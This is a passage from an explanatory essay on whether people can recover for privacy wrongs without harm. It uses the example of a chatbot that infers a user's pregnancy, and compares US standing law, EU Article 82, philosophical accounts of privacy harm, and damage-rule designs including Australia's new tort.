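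| Kept traces of her messages in a trained model | Almost certainly dismissed. She can't show that the model would ever reveal them. | Probably rejected. She can't show that anyone could get her data out of the model. |
| Showed the inference to a stranger | Probably heard. Someone outside the company read a private fact next to her name. | Probably a modest award. She can show that a stranger read it and that this embarrassed or worried her. |

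The exposure is Ana's best claim in both systems, for nearly the same reason. The systems differ most on the inference and the profile. An American judge asks whether the company's act resembles a wrong that courts have long recognized, and if it doesn't, Ana's distress may not help her. A European judge asks how the act affected her, so evidence that she slept badly or stopped using the service could decide the claim. If her national court follows Germany's highest civil court and treats loss of control as damage in itself, she might not need that evidence for the exposure. The German court's reasoning is harder to extend to a record that was never exposed.

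Under both systems, a person who never finds out gets nothing, though the European Ana can demand a copy of her profile. Her hardest case in both is the one involving the model. The EDPB wants companies to be able to show the authorities that their models are anonymous, so a regulator can demand technical evidence that Ana would struggle to produce. A complaint to the regulator is therefore likely to achieve more than a lawsuit, though she won't receive any money from it.

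### New liability rules that mostly omit privacy

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove damage. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's institutions, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October.

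The withdrawal removed help with evidence, which people like Ana most lack, but it may have made little difference to her. A meal-planning chatbot would probably not have been a high-risk system, and it is harder for her to prove what the inference did to her than to connect it to the company.

The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

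The damage must, however, be one of these:

- death or physical injury, or medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than property used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

The directive's recitals state that a privacy infringement is not enough on its own to create liability under the directive. The fault that showed Ana's profile to a stranger was a defect in the ordinary sense, but it copied her data without destroying or corrupting it. She might have a claim if the leak caused a medically diagnosed anxiety disorder. If it caused only embarrassment, she would have to rely on Article 82, which the directive leaves intact.

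The larger change could come from the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would create a limited exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The Irish presidency of the Council went further in a draft that leaked in September 2026, before the national governments settled their negotiating position. According to noyb's *AI*, the draft would have automatically given companies an overriding interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", including data about people who had never been their customers.

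noyb calls this "digital expropriation", and it is campaigning against the plan, so its account is not neutral. The Cologne appeal court had already let Meta rely on legitimate interests for public posts. But under the current rule a company has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and can lose, as a presumption in its favour would make much less likely. Nothing changes until the governments and the European Parliament settle on a common text.

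These amendments would make it harder to show an infringement but would leave the word "damage" in Article 82 unchanged. The exception for leftover sensitive data would probably not protect a company that deliberately recorded a customer's pregnancy in her profile, but it might well protect one that trained a model on Ana's messages after a reasonable attempt to filter out health information. A court would then reject her claim over the model without considering whether she had lost control of her data.

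## Can a person be wronged if nothing bad follows?

Suppose Ana never learns about the profile or the stranger, and her life goes exactly as it would have if the company had never worked out that she was pregnant. Philosophers disagree about whether the company has still wronged her.

To wrong someone is to treat her in a way she has a right not to be treated. To harm her, on the usual definition, is to leave her worse off. Someone who wins a job fairly harms the runner-up without wronging him. The disagreement is about whether a company can wrong someone without harming her.

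### Privacy as protection from consequences

Some people think privacy matters only because of what others might do with information. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, describe privacy as a shield against harm from the use of personal data. They borrow Solove's example of a religious leader who has no use for secrecy because he wants everyone to know his role, but who doesn't want anyone to discriminate against him for it.

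This view fits how courts calculate compensation. A judge awards damages to put someone back in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and Ana is already in that position. Adar and Perry note in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

In *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, Doyle (2009) accepts an uncomfortable implication of the view, arguing that secretly watching someone is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. He would still punish voyeurs severely when they are caught, because discovery can do grave harm. In practice, his view would spare hardly anyone from punishment, since courts only deal with voyeurs who have been caught.

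Doyle's view implies that a voyeur can avoid doing wrong by hiding well. If two men drill holes in a changing room wall and a cleaner finds only one of the holes, Doyle has to say that the other man did nothing wrong. A company could use the same reasoning to claim that it treats its users better by making sure they never find out what it has inferred about them. Doyle could reply that no real voyeur can be certain of staying hidden, so each one risks distressing someone. That is true, but most people's objection to the voyeur doesn't depend on his chances of getting caught.

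### A right over oneself

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets, and you never find out. He does you no harm in any ordinary sense, but Ripstein thinks he wrongs you as soon as he lies down, because it is up to you who uses your house. Ripstein says the same about your body.

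The old trespass rule that Justice Thomas cited in the TransUnion case also applies when no damage is done. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), a North Carolina court applied it to a man who had only gone onto someone's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush.

A voyeur doesn't enter anything, so his wrong needs a slightly different explanation. Stanley Benn, one of the philosophers Doyle criticises, argued that a secret watcher deceives his victim about her own situation. She chooses to undress because she believes she is alone, and he has made that belief false without telling her. This explains why he wrongs her even if she never finds out.

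This reasoning is harder to apply to inferences. Ana owns her house, but she doesn't own the fact that she is pregnant, and her sister does nothing wrong by noticing that she has stopped drinking wine. A right that forbade everyone to draw conclusions about her would be absurd. Her complaint against the company has to be narrower, perhaps that she gave it her messages for help with meals and it used them to build a health record. Similarly, a guest she invites to dinner may not go upstairs and read the letters in her desk.

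### Control and the norms of a setting

Many privacy laws rest on the idea that privacy is control over one's information. In an influential 1967 definition, Alan Westin described privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this account, Ana lost some privacy when the company recorded her pregnancy, even if nothing else happened, because she no longer decided who knew.

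But the sister's guess also takes away Ana's control, so loss of control can't be enough to show that someone wronged her. Gajavalli and colleagues add the practical objection that companies usually offer control by asking for consent, and people can't realistically study every notice. Once a data broker has their information, people have no say over where it goes next.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity handles the sister's case better. Nissenbaum thinks people care less about restricting information than about "ensuring that it flows appropriately". Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant and the doctor tells her employer, the doctor breaks the norms of medicine, even if the employer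 is delighted for her.

Under the theory, whether an inference about Ana is appropriate depends on how it is used. A human dietitian who heard her questions would probably suspect a pregnancy, and Ana would want the dietitian to warn her off unpasteurised cheese. The chatbot's inference might be equally appropriate while it is answering her. Keeping the inference in a permanent profile is more doubtful, and showing it to a stranger is plainly inappropriate.

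Gajavalli and colleagues object that Nissenbaum's theory covers only meaningful facts, such as someone's age, and leaves out facts that a system infers from other data. This seems too strong, since Nissenbaum has applied the theory to AI inference in her work with Engelmann. Their more serious objection is that once a practice becomes normal, it may be hard to condemn under a theory based on norms. Chatbots are so new that companies are helping to set the norms by which people will judge them. Nissenbaum responds by testing established practices against the purposes of the setting. That helps in medicine, where people broadly agree on the purpose, but it is less clear what a general-purpose chatbot is for.

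### Calo's two kinds of harm

In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011), the law professor Ryan Calo separates the question of harm from the question of violation. He puts nearly all privacy harms into two categories:

- **Subjective harm** is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety or embarrassment that comes with it.
- **Objective harm** is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person.

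He compares them to assault and battery. In American tort law, battery is the blow and assault is the fear of it.

One of Calo's examples is an 1881 Michigan case in which a woman in labour let a man stay in the room because she took him for her doctor's assistant. She later found out that he was an untrained acquaintance, and the court let her recover damages. In Calo's terms, the harm came when she found out. Ana would likewise suffer a subjective harm if she found out about the stranger, and an objective one if her insurer used the pregnancy to raise her premium. If neither happens, she suffers no privacy harm under his account.

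Calo accepts that this leaves out the hidden Peeping Tom. He thinks we see harm there because we know about the watcher and imagine how the victim would feel if she knew. To test this, he imagines an inventor who uses a telescope to watch the private lives of creatures on a distant planet, whom she can never affect. This doesn't trouble him, although she sees as much as the Peeping Tom does.

The telescope may not be a fair test, because the creatures are so remote that the inventor has no relationship with them to betray. If she pointed it at her neighbour's bathroom and told nobody, many people would object again. But Calo calls the Peeping Tom's spying a privacy violation without a privacy harm, so he doesn't need to show that it wasn't wrong.

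Harm can also occur without a violation, as when Ana's sister tells their parents. Calo goes further and counts the distress of a man with paranoid delusions who believes someone is watching him, even though nobody has done anything to him.

### Citron and Solove's longer list

*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) defines harm as something that leaves people or society worse off. It lists seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. It divides autonomy harms into coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and chilling effects, where people hold back from lawful activities.

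We can test whether an item on this list is an injury or another name for a violation by asking whether the violation could happen without it. A company can leak someone's secret without damaging her friendships, and it can track people without changing what they do, so a damaged friendship and a chilling effect are both separate injuries. But a company can't break a duty to inform its customers without failing to inform them, so calling that failure a harm renames the violation without identifying any further effect on the customers.

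Citron and Solove could answer that people need information to choose. If Ana would have used a different app had she known about the profile, the company's silence deprived her of that choice. This is a good answer for Ana, but it treats the lost choice as the injury, and a customer who would have kept using the app anyway has not lost that choice. Thwarted expectations raise the same problem. So does lack of control, which is why German judges and their critics disagree about whether it is damage or only a cause of damage.

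Citron and Solove also argue that small harms add up. One unwanted email is a trivial nuisance, but hundreds or thousands of companies emailing millions of people cause a lot of annoyance in total. This argument requires each instance to do some harm, as an email does by taking a little of someone's time, so it doesn't cover inferences that affect no one, however many there are. To include those, Citron and Solove would need to show a harm to society that doesn't consist of harms to individuals, such as the power that companies gain by knowing so much about everyone.

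### Whether a risk is itself a harm

If being at risk is a harm, the company may have harmed Ana even if she never finds out and the profile never leaks again. Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that it is. Other things being equal, people would rather not run a risk, and she argues that they have a legitimate interest in avoiding it. On her view, someone who puts them at risk against their wishes therefore makes them worse off, even if the danger passes.

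Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. Bowen thinks everyone should agree that what she did matters morally, but he doubts that the risk harmed the housemate, who is no worse off than if nothing had happened. If the housemate hears about it the next morning, she may be frightened and buy a lock for her door, but those are effects of finding out. Bowen concludes that risks are rarely or never harmful in themselves, so their moral importance must come from something else.

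Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), makes a similar argument with a bingo machine. The machine holds twenty balls and is wired to a gun pointed at Adam, who knows nothing about it. The gun fires if ball 13 comes out. Rowe asks us to imagine someone who is looking after Adam's interests, can predict the draw perfectly, and knows that ball 13 will not come out. That person would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, which suggests that the risk alone does not make Adam worse off.

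Nobody has that knowledge in real life, and people pay to reduce risks all the time. But their willingness to pay shows only that a risk is worth avoiding beforehand, not that those who escaped unharmed lost anything, so Rowe and Bowen have the stronger argument.

The philosopher John Oberdiek offers another defence of Finkelstein's conclusion. He says that a risk can harm people by reducing their safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, even if he never tries. Rowe replies that a trap changes the path itself, whereas some risks exist only in the mind of the person who takes them. A badly secured database is more like the trap, because the weakness is real whether or not a thief has noticed it. Oberdiek's argument may therefore apply better to data than to Russian roulette. Even so, Ana loses a safe option only if she would otherwise have had a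 safe place to ask her questions.

The dispute matters for the law too. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concluded that if torts and crimes both require harm, imposing a risk, understood as a statistical frequency, should be neither. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the reckless driver who hits nobody. But Rowe and Bowen both accept that imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful. On their arguments, even if the company defeats Ana's claim that the risk injured her, it must still answer the charge that it had no right to expose her to that risk.

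### When only a machine reads the message

Richard Posner, the judge who later ruled against Derek Gubala over his old cable records, defended the US government's electronic surveillance in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005). He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers sifted the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might be useful to intelligence officers. He argued that this protected privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being and the sifting kept people from reading most of the data.

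This makes some sense, because people feel embarrassed in front of other people, and a computer doesn't gossip or think less of anyone. Posner did take embarrassment seriously. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), he described a woman who learns that nude photographs secretly taken of her were seen by a stranger in a remote country and then destroyed. He accepted that her distress was a harm, even if it had no rational basis. He would presumably say the same about Ana if she found out about the stranger. But on his 2005 argument, the company did not invade her privacy by having a model infer her pregnancy and store that inference where nobody looked.

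Calo replies that machines can act on what they process. He imagines police who scan a psychologist's notes and automatically send a fine to every patient who mentions smoking marijuana. No officer reads the notes, but the patients are still fined for what they said in confidence. By 2011 the law professor Danielle Citron had documented automated systems that cut off people's welfare benefits and wrongly identified parents as owing child support.

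In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that collection and analysis by a computer count as a possible invasion of privacy only once a person sees the data. His example was the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Documents leaked by Snowden showed that it had collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, considered whether people feel less shy in front of machines because machines are less intelligent. It argued that whether an eavesdropper invades privacy does not depend on its intelligence, although a more intelligent one, human or not, picks out more.

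Posner's computers searched for names and phone numbers. The model in Ana's case put several innocent questions together and wrote down what they meant, as a nosy human reader would have done. Posner's argument is still reasonable for a spam filter that scans a message and keeps nothing, but it is much weaker once a system records a conclusion that any employee with access can read.

The fines and the lost benefits show that a person can be harmed without a human reading their data, which is enough to defeat Posner's argument as a general rule. But they are bad consequences, so they don't show that a machine wrongs someone by drawing a conclusion that nobody uses. Only an account like Ripstein's or Nissenbaum's could support that claim.

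### What people expect and how they behave

People may also hold back simply because they know a machine could be drawing conclusions about them. Calo compares this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard is watching, so they behave as if he always is. If Ana suspected that her chatbot kept a health profile on her, she might stop asking it about nausea.

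Gajavalli and colleagues surveyed 400 college and university students online about the harms AI inference could cause. They assigned each student to consider either an AI system that predicts which students will drop out of a course or one that recommends job candidates. The students rated 14 possible harms, including bias, manipulation and stress, for six types of inferred data, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree that the harm could result) to 2 (strongly agree).

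On average, participants agreed that almost all the harms could follow from inferences about demographics, emotional state or disability. They thought inferences about motivation or problem-solving could be harmful in education but not in hiring. They mostly disagreed that the data were inherently private, except for emotional states and disabilities. Women were often more worried than men. For example, when asked whether inferring emotions to predict dropouts would invade privacy, women gave an average rating of 1.00 and men 0.28.

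The researchers found that answers about the 14 harms were correlated strongly enough to measure one underlying thing, which they call privacy harm but which could also be general disapproval. Their list includes "invasion of privacy", "violation of ethics" and "lack of user control", which describe wrongs at least as much as injuries, and a student who dislikes the whole idea of AI in hiring might agree with every item. The researchers asked what could happen, so their results can't show how often any of it does. They acknowledge that an online sample may not represent American students generally, and they did not study the effects of surveillance alone.

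Evidence about actual behaviour is more mixed. Calo cites an experiment in which customers buying embarrassing products felt more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till. In another experiment he cites, people paid more for honour-system coffee when a picture of eyes hung above the collection box. The second finding looks less secure now, because a 2017 meta-analysis found that such pictures do not make people more generous overall.

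A study outside the laboratory gives better support. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Readership fell at once and the longer-term trend worsened, although reading the articles was legal. People may be less cautious with a chatbot company because it can't arrest them.

This kind of research can show that some apparently harmless practices have consequences. If people stop asking about symptoms because they fear being profiled, they lose useful advice, which anyone would count as a harm. Surveys can't show whether a practice is right or wrong. The students mostly did not consider motivation private, but that doesn't give an employer the right to infer it secretly.

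Experiments on behaviour also can't detect a wrong to Ana if she never finds out, because she behaves just as she would have otherwise. The evidence is still relevant to her case if the question is which rule to adopt. A rule that allowed secret profiles as long as nobody discovered them would be public, and people who knew about it could reasonably suspect every service they used. Someone who cares only about consequences could therefore support a ban on such profiles without believing that the company wronged Ana. Ripstein's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on how other users would react.

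## Which approach should govern AI systems?

Lawmakers can choose a rule without first deciding whether the company wronged Ana. They can ask who would receive the money under each rule, what the rule would cost to run and how it would change what companies do.

### The case for requiring an injury

Courts have limited time, so people with serious losses wait longer if people with none also sue. Americans filed about 1,822 data privacy class actions in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2022, according to Maatman and Riley in *DMCAR Trend #6*. They defend companies in class actions, and their count mixes privacy suits with data breach suits, so it is only a rough guide. Europe could face the same problem. Ineta Ziemele, the EU judge who said all 1.2 million victims of the Latvian breach were entitled to compensation, also said the state lacked the resources to handle their cases if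 they all went to court, Daily Baltic reported.

Another worry is that lawyers choose the cases. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $100, so lawyers look for violations they can multiply across a large class. Truck drivers sued BNSF, an American railway, under BIPA after having to scan their fingerprints at its yards. A jury awarded $228 million, a judge vacated the award because of its size, and BNSF settled for $75 million in 2024. The drivers' lawyers planned to ask for up to 35% of that, or $26.2 million, according to Leader's Edge (2025). Citron and Solove, who want courts to require harm less often, concede that many class actions become a "shake down" in which companies pay the lawyers to go away.

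The totals can also be out of proportion to the violation. Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and Riley work, complains that lawyers sue over ordinary technology under decades-old laws that fix damages per violation, which creates "outsized exposure for routine business practices" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Citron and Solove partly agree, pointing out that paying a billion people a few cents each would do little for them but could put a company out of business, and that the threat might lead other companies to abandon useful services.

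Finally, a regulator may be better than a court at judging a small risk spread over millions of people. A judge in a private suit mostly sees the evidence the two parties choose to present. A regulator can demand technical tests of a model, compare it with competitors' models and decide that fixing the model would do more good than a payment.

The evidence supports concerns about damages better than it supports an injury requirement. After Illinois limited BIPA damages to one award per person, new BIPA class actions fell about 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to Legal Newsline. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #4* links the drop to the new limit, though some companies had probably also started asking for consent. Illinois did not require proof of injury, so a legislature may be able to discourage lawsuits just by changing the damages available.

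Settlements are large but rarely ruinous for the biggest companies. The top five American privacy settlements in the first half of 2026 totaled $624 million, and the top five data breach settlements totaled $309.7 million, according to Duane Morris (2026). The top five antitrust settlements totaled almost $35 billion. These totals are a poor guide to what a small company faces, and Clearview could not have paid its potential liability.

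One problem with leaving enforcement entirely to regulators is that they lack staff and money. Citron and Solove write that American agencies and state attorneys general can bring only a handful of privacy cases a year, which is why legislators often let individuals sue as well. An agency's priorities can also change after an election, as the FTC's have.

An injury requirement also takes up court time, because the parties argue about the injury before they argue about anything else. It can distort the argument too, by leading plaintiffs to argue about harms they didn't sue over. Citron and Solove describe iPhone users who sued Apple because apps were collecting their personal data without consent. The users persuaded a judge that they had been harmed, in part by pointing out that sending the data drained their batteries and took up storage space.

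### The case for paying people who have lost nothing yet

Victims often can't tell where a fraudster got their details. According to NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data*, 24% of Americans who suffered identity theft in 2021 had learned of a breach at an organisation that held their data, compared with 11% of other people. The difference suggests that breaches contribute to identity theft. But about three-quarters of the victims knew of no recent breach, and the rest couldn't be sure that the breach they knew about had caused the theft.

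The company usually has the deciding evidence, as Google did in Thomas Thele's case. If a claimant must prove what only the company can see, a company that keeps few records has an advantage over one that keeps good ones. Tschider, who studied 225 American data breach cases from 2005 to 2022, describes challenges to standing as a "nearly insurmountable obstacle" to such suits.

A company decides how carefully to build a system before anyone has lost anything. If it expects to pay for only a small part of the losses it causes, it has too little reason to spend money preventing them.

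Payments without proof of loss don't solve every problem, though. *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, a commentary on the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's work, points out that algorithms can exclude people from opportunities they never see. Someone who doesn't know that a system hid a job advert from her won't claim either €100 or her lost salary.

Most people who do know about a payment don't claim it either. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 American consumer settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015. Among settlements that required people to file a claim, the median claim rate was 9%. Larger settlements had lower rates, so only about 4% of all the people notified filed a claim. When the notice came mainly by email, the average rate was about 3%. In a separate online test, only about 40% of participants understood how to get their refund, so low claim rates don't show that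 people were indifferent. But they do mean that a settlement can cost a company a lot without compensating many of its customers.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's model exposes the personal details of 1,000,000 people. As a result, 0.5% of them, or 5,000 people, later lose €2,000 each to fraud. The total loss is €10 million, or €10 per person exposed.

| What the law requires | Who collects | What the company pays |
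|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a proven financial loss | One in ten of the 5,000 victims | €1 million |
| €100 for each person exposed | 5% of those exposed | €5 million |
| €100 for each person exposed | Everyone exposed | €100 million |
| €1,000 for each person exposed | 5% of those exposed | €50 million |
| €1,000 for each person exposed | Everyone exposed | €1 billion |

Suppose the company could have prevented the leak by spending €4 million on testing. The tests would have been worthwhile because they would have saved people €10 million. But a company that expected to pay only €1 million in compensation would save money by skipping them, while one that expected to pay €5 million would run them. A company that expected to pay €1 billion would have reason to spend far more than €10 million on prevention, or to withdraw the product even if people found it useful.

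Under the injury rule, the share of the loss that the company pays depends only on the proportion of victims who can trace their losses to the leak. If one in ten can, the company pays a tenth of the loss, whether the leak affects a thousand people or a hundred million. If nine in ten could, the injury rule would work well and there would be little need for another rule.

One in ten may be too optimistic. About 9% of US residents reported identity theft in 2021, and 59% of those victims lost money, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prevalence of Identity Theft in the United States*. At those rates, about 53,000 of the million people would lose money to identity theft within a year even without the leak, and the leak adds 5,000. If a victim could prove only that the company had exposed her details and that she had later lost money, the chance that this leak was responsible would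 be about one in twelve. A court that asks whether something is more likely than not would reject her claim and the other 4,999, although the leak undoubtedly cost people €10 million.

With fixed payments, the result depends on the size of the payment and on how many people collect it. The company pays the right total if 10% of people claim €100 each, or if 1% claim €1,000 each. Given the FTC's figures, the 5% in the table is realistic for a settlement with claim forms, but a court could avoid the forms because a chatbot company knows its users' accounts and could pay them automatically. It would then pay €100 million. Many American settlements also fix the total in advance, so the company pays the same amount however few people claim.

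The loss per victim matters less. Americans who lost money to identity theft in 2021 had an average direct loss of $880. Using €880 instead of €2,000 as the loss per victim lowers the total loss to €4.4 million. Awards of €100 each, with 5% claiming, would then slightly exceed the total loss instead of falling short of it.

The most important assumption is that people lose only money. Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for the loss of control over a phone number and some profile details. If exposure does each person €100 of harm, the leak did €110 million of damage, and paying everyone €100 is about right. If exposure alone does no harm, the same payment is ten times too high. So people who disagree about whether loss of control is a harm will disagree about the right payment, even if they accept every other number.

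These rules have no effect if nobody discovers the leak, so each depends on an enforced duty to report leaks.

### Requiring harm only for compensation

The company would pay exactly €10 million if it automatically sent each of the million people €10. This would deter it properly, but €10 would be almost useless as compensation to a fraud victim who lost €2,000.

Citron and Solove propose tying the harm requirement to the aim of a privacy lawsuit, which may be to compensate people, to deter violations, or to put things right by other means, such as an order. They would require harm only when the aim is compensation. When the aim is deterrence, they would have the court set whatever sum would discourage the violation. They also suggest that legislatures could let courts require harm if a regulator has already punished the company enough, to reduce the risk of punishing it twice.

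The proposal is persuasive about the purpose of statutory damages, but judges would find it hard to apply. To set the right sum in the example, a judge would need to know how many people would suffer fraud and how much they would lose, and neither figure is available soon after a leak.

A law that ignores harm also needs a way to deal with people who go looking for violations. Melody Stoops, an American, bought at least 35 mobile phones hoping to receive illegal telemarketing calls and sue over them. A court dismissed her case because the calls had not invaded her privacy. Citron and Solove defend her because she caught companies that the agencies had missed. The man who collected breaches involving Google Fonts could make the same defence. The cases differ somewhat because the telemarketers were already calling strangers unlawfully, whereas he arranged the breaches himself. The law would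 have to distinguish between them without relying on harm.

*Enforcing Digital Privacy* proposes splitting the two jobs between the federal government and individuals. The government would sue for statutory damages, which would vary with the type of data and the context, and pass the money on to consumers. Individuals could sue only over injuries the violation caused. This would remove lawyers' incentive to multiply $100 claims, but it would bring back the problem that the government can pursue only a few cases.

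### Cofone's liability for exploitation

In *Pervasive Data Harms*, Cofone (2023) argues that compensating people for financial and physical consequences is important but insufficient. He would make companies pay for the privacy harm itself, so that they bear the risks of exploiting people's information. In *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* (2023), he adds that the amount they pay should depend on the harm to the victim, not on how badly the company behaved.

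Cofone therefore keeps the harm requirement that Citron and Solove would drop from many cases, but he counts more things as harm. His approach resembles the EU's Article 82 when a court accepts loss of control as damage, and it shares the difficulty of putting a price on the harm. Pasquale (2024), who admires Cofone's book, names better valuation of privacy harms as one of two areas that need more work.

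The idea of exploitation fits some AI systems better than others. If Ana's company used her pregnancy to sell advertising for prams, it plainly exploited her information. If it kept the inference only because an engineer forgot to set a deletion date, "exploitation" seems the wrong word, though the profile is just as revealing. *Recognizing Privacy Harm* raises a similar difficulty about schools and hospitals, which often monitor people to protect them rather than for profit.

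### Orders, caps, profits and the burden of proof

Several more limited designs would each solve part of the problem.

**Injunctions and deletion without injury.** The GDPR already lets people demand the erasure of unlawfully processed data without showing damage. A judge who orders a company to stop a practice or delete data doesn't have to put a value on Ana's loss, and stopping an unlawful practice seldom ruins a company whose main business is lawful. But an order mostly affects the future, so a company could profile its customers for years, stop when a judge tells it to, and keep what it earned.

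**Capped or tiered damages.** A cap on total damages prevents ruin, but it can also remove the incentive to limit a leak. With damages of €100 per person and a cap of €20 million, a company that has exposed 200,000 people pays nothing more for exposing another 800,000. A cap that rises with revenue works better for large companies but doesn't remove the problem. Tiers would let a legislature set a lower sum for leaking an email address than for revealing a pregnancy. Paying these sums automatically would spare victims from filling out claim forms. Ziemele suggested waiving vehicle inspection fees for victims of the Latvian breach, and a chatbot company could credit its users' accounts. But the FTC has long been suspicious of settlements that pay in coupons, and a free month of the chatbot would be poor compensation to Ana for the leak of what she told it.

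**Surrender of profits** takes the company's gain and doesn't require anyone to measure the user's loss. Its usual weakness is that companies can say one person's data earned them nothing. An opinion by Advocate General Laila Medina in November 2026 makes this harder to argue in Europe. A German consumer federation had challenged Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), Medina thinks users pay when they disclose their data and consent to its commercial use, because the data have economic value for the company and bring in advertising revenue. In her view, Meta could still offer the service in exchange for data but could not call it free.

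If data is a form of payment, a lawyer for Ana could argue that a company that uses her data for more than she agreed to has overcharged her. But the opinion is about advertising claims, not damages, and the Court has yet to decide the case. The opinion describes what data is worth to the operator, which may be quite different from what a user loses, and gives no way to calculate one person's share. A remedy of this kind would probably also need new legislation, because Article 82 provides only for compensation. European regulators can already take a company's gains into account when setting fines.

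Making companies surrender their profits would do little about accidents. The company in the example saved €4 million by not testing, but it earned nothing from the leak itself.

The law could shift the burden of proof by presuming that a company caused a loss unless the company proved otherwise. In the example, the company could not prove where each fraudster had obtained a victim's details, so it might have to pay the 53,000 people who would have lost money anyway. At the American average of $880, that would add about $47 million to its bill.

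The burden of proof would be fairer if it covered only facts the company can check. Ana's company can find out whether its software processed her messages, who opened her profile and whether it deleted the record. It is reasonable to make the company prove these facts, and to decide them against it if it kept no logs.

### Australia's tort

Australia has tried a combination of these ideas since 10 June 2025. The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* lets people sue over an invasion of privacy "without proof of damage". The defendant must have intruded on the claimant's seclusion, for example by watching or recording her private activities, or misused information about her. Misuse includes collecting, using or disclosing the information, whether or not it is true.

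The claimant must prove several other things instead of damage:

- someone in her position would reasonably have expected privacy;
- the invasion was serious;
- the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly;
- the public interest in her privacy outweighs competing interests such as free expression.

A court deciding whether an invasion was serious can consider how much offence, distress or harm to dignity it was likely to cause an ordinary person in Ana's position. It doesn't need evidence that she suffered any of these. It can award money for distress, but its combined award for non-financial loss and punishment can't exceed A$478,550 or the maximum for defamation, whichever is higher. It can also order the defendant to apologise, surrender its profits, or destroy material that it obtained or made through the invasion. An order to destroy material might cover the inference about Ana as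 well as the messages it was based on.

The expected surge in lawsuits has not happened. Leder and Ferrali, two Australian lawyers, report that more than a year after the law took effect, no court had decided a case under it at a full trial. A likely test case, brought by a politician's wife against the *Herald Sun* newspaper, settled in November 2025. The first published ruling, in October 2025, was an urgent injunction in a case about an alleged extortion campaign and wedding photos posted online, according to Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025).

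This is some evidence that a country can drop the damage requirement without overwhelming its courts, but it is limited because the law is new and Australia differs from the United States in other ways. The losing side in an Australian lawsuit usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs, and the law sets no minimum award per person that lawyers could multiply across a class action. The early disputes have also been about photographs and newspapers, so nobody knows how the law applies to AI.

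The fault requirement would produce an odd result for Ana. Her best claim in America and Europe, the exposure to a stranger, would probably fail in Australia because the leak was a mistake. To win, she would have to show that the company knew about a substantial risk of such a leak and unjustifiably ignored it. Her claim over the inference might do better, since the company built the profile on purpose, though a judge could still decide that an entry nobody read was not serious.

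The time limits can also prevent claims over hidden profiles. A claimant normally has one year from when she learns of the invasion and no more than three years from when it happened. A court can extend the time limit to six years at most. If Ana discovered a seven-year-old profile, she would be too late to sue over its creation.

### What Article III would allow

In the United States, any approach that lets people sue in federal court must also satisfy Article III's injury requirement. Government agencies don't have to show that a consumer was injured, so Congress could authorize the FTC to impose larger fines, order broader deletion or collect damages for consumers.

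Private claimants have fewer options. Citron and Solove acknowledge that their proposal conflicts with the *TransUnion* ruling and would require a substantial change in the law. Congress can't make that change with an ordinary statute. Citron and Solove consider the ruling especially unfair under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because Congress had given people a federal claim in exchange for restricting their right to sue credit agencies under state law for defamation and invasion of privacy. Many of the 6,332 people whose files TransUnion never sent out had lost their state-law claims and then could not bring the federal claim in federal court.

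Congress might avoid the standing problem by modeling a privacy statute on an older law. Since 1863, private people have been able to sue contractors who defraud the government and receive a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that these plaintiffs have standing because they are pursuing the government's claim and not their own. A privacy statute could allow similar suits, with most of each penalty going to the Treasury. This approach carries some risk because some judges have questioned whether such suits leave the president enough control over law enforcement.

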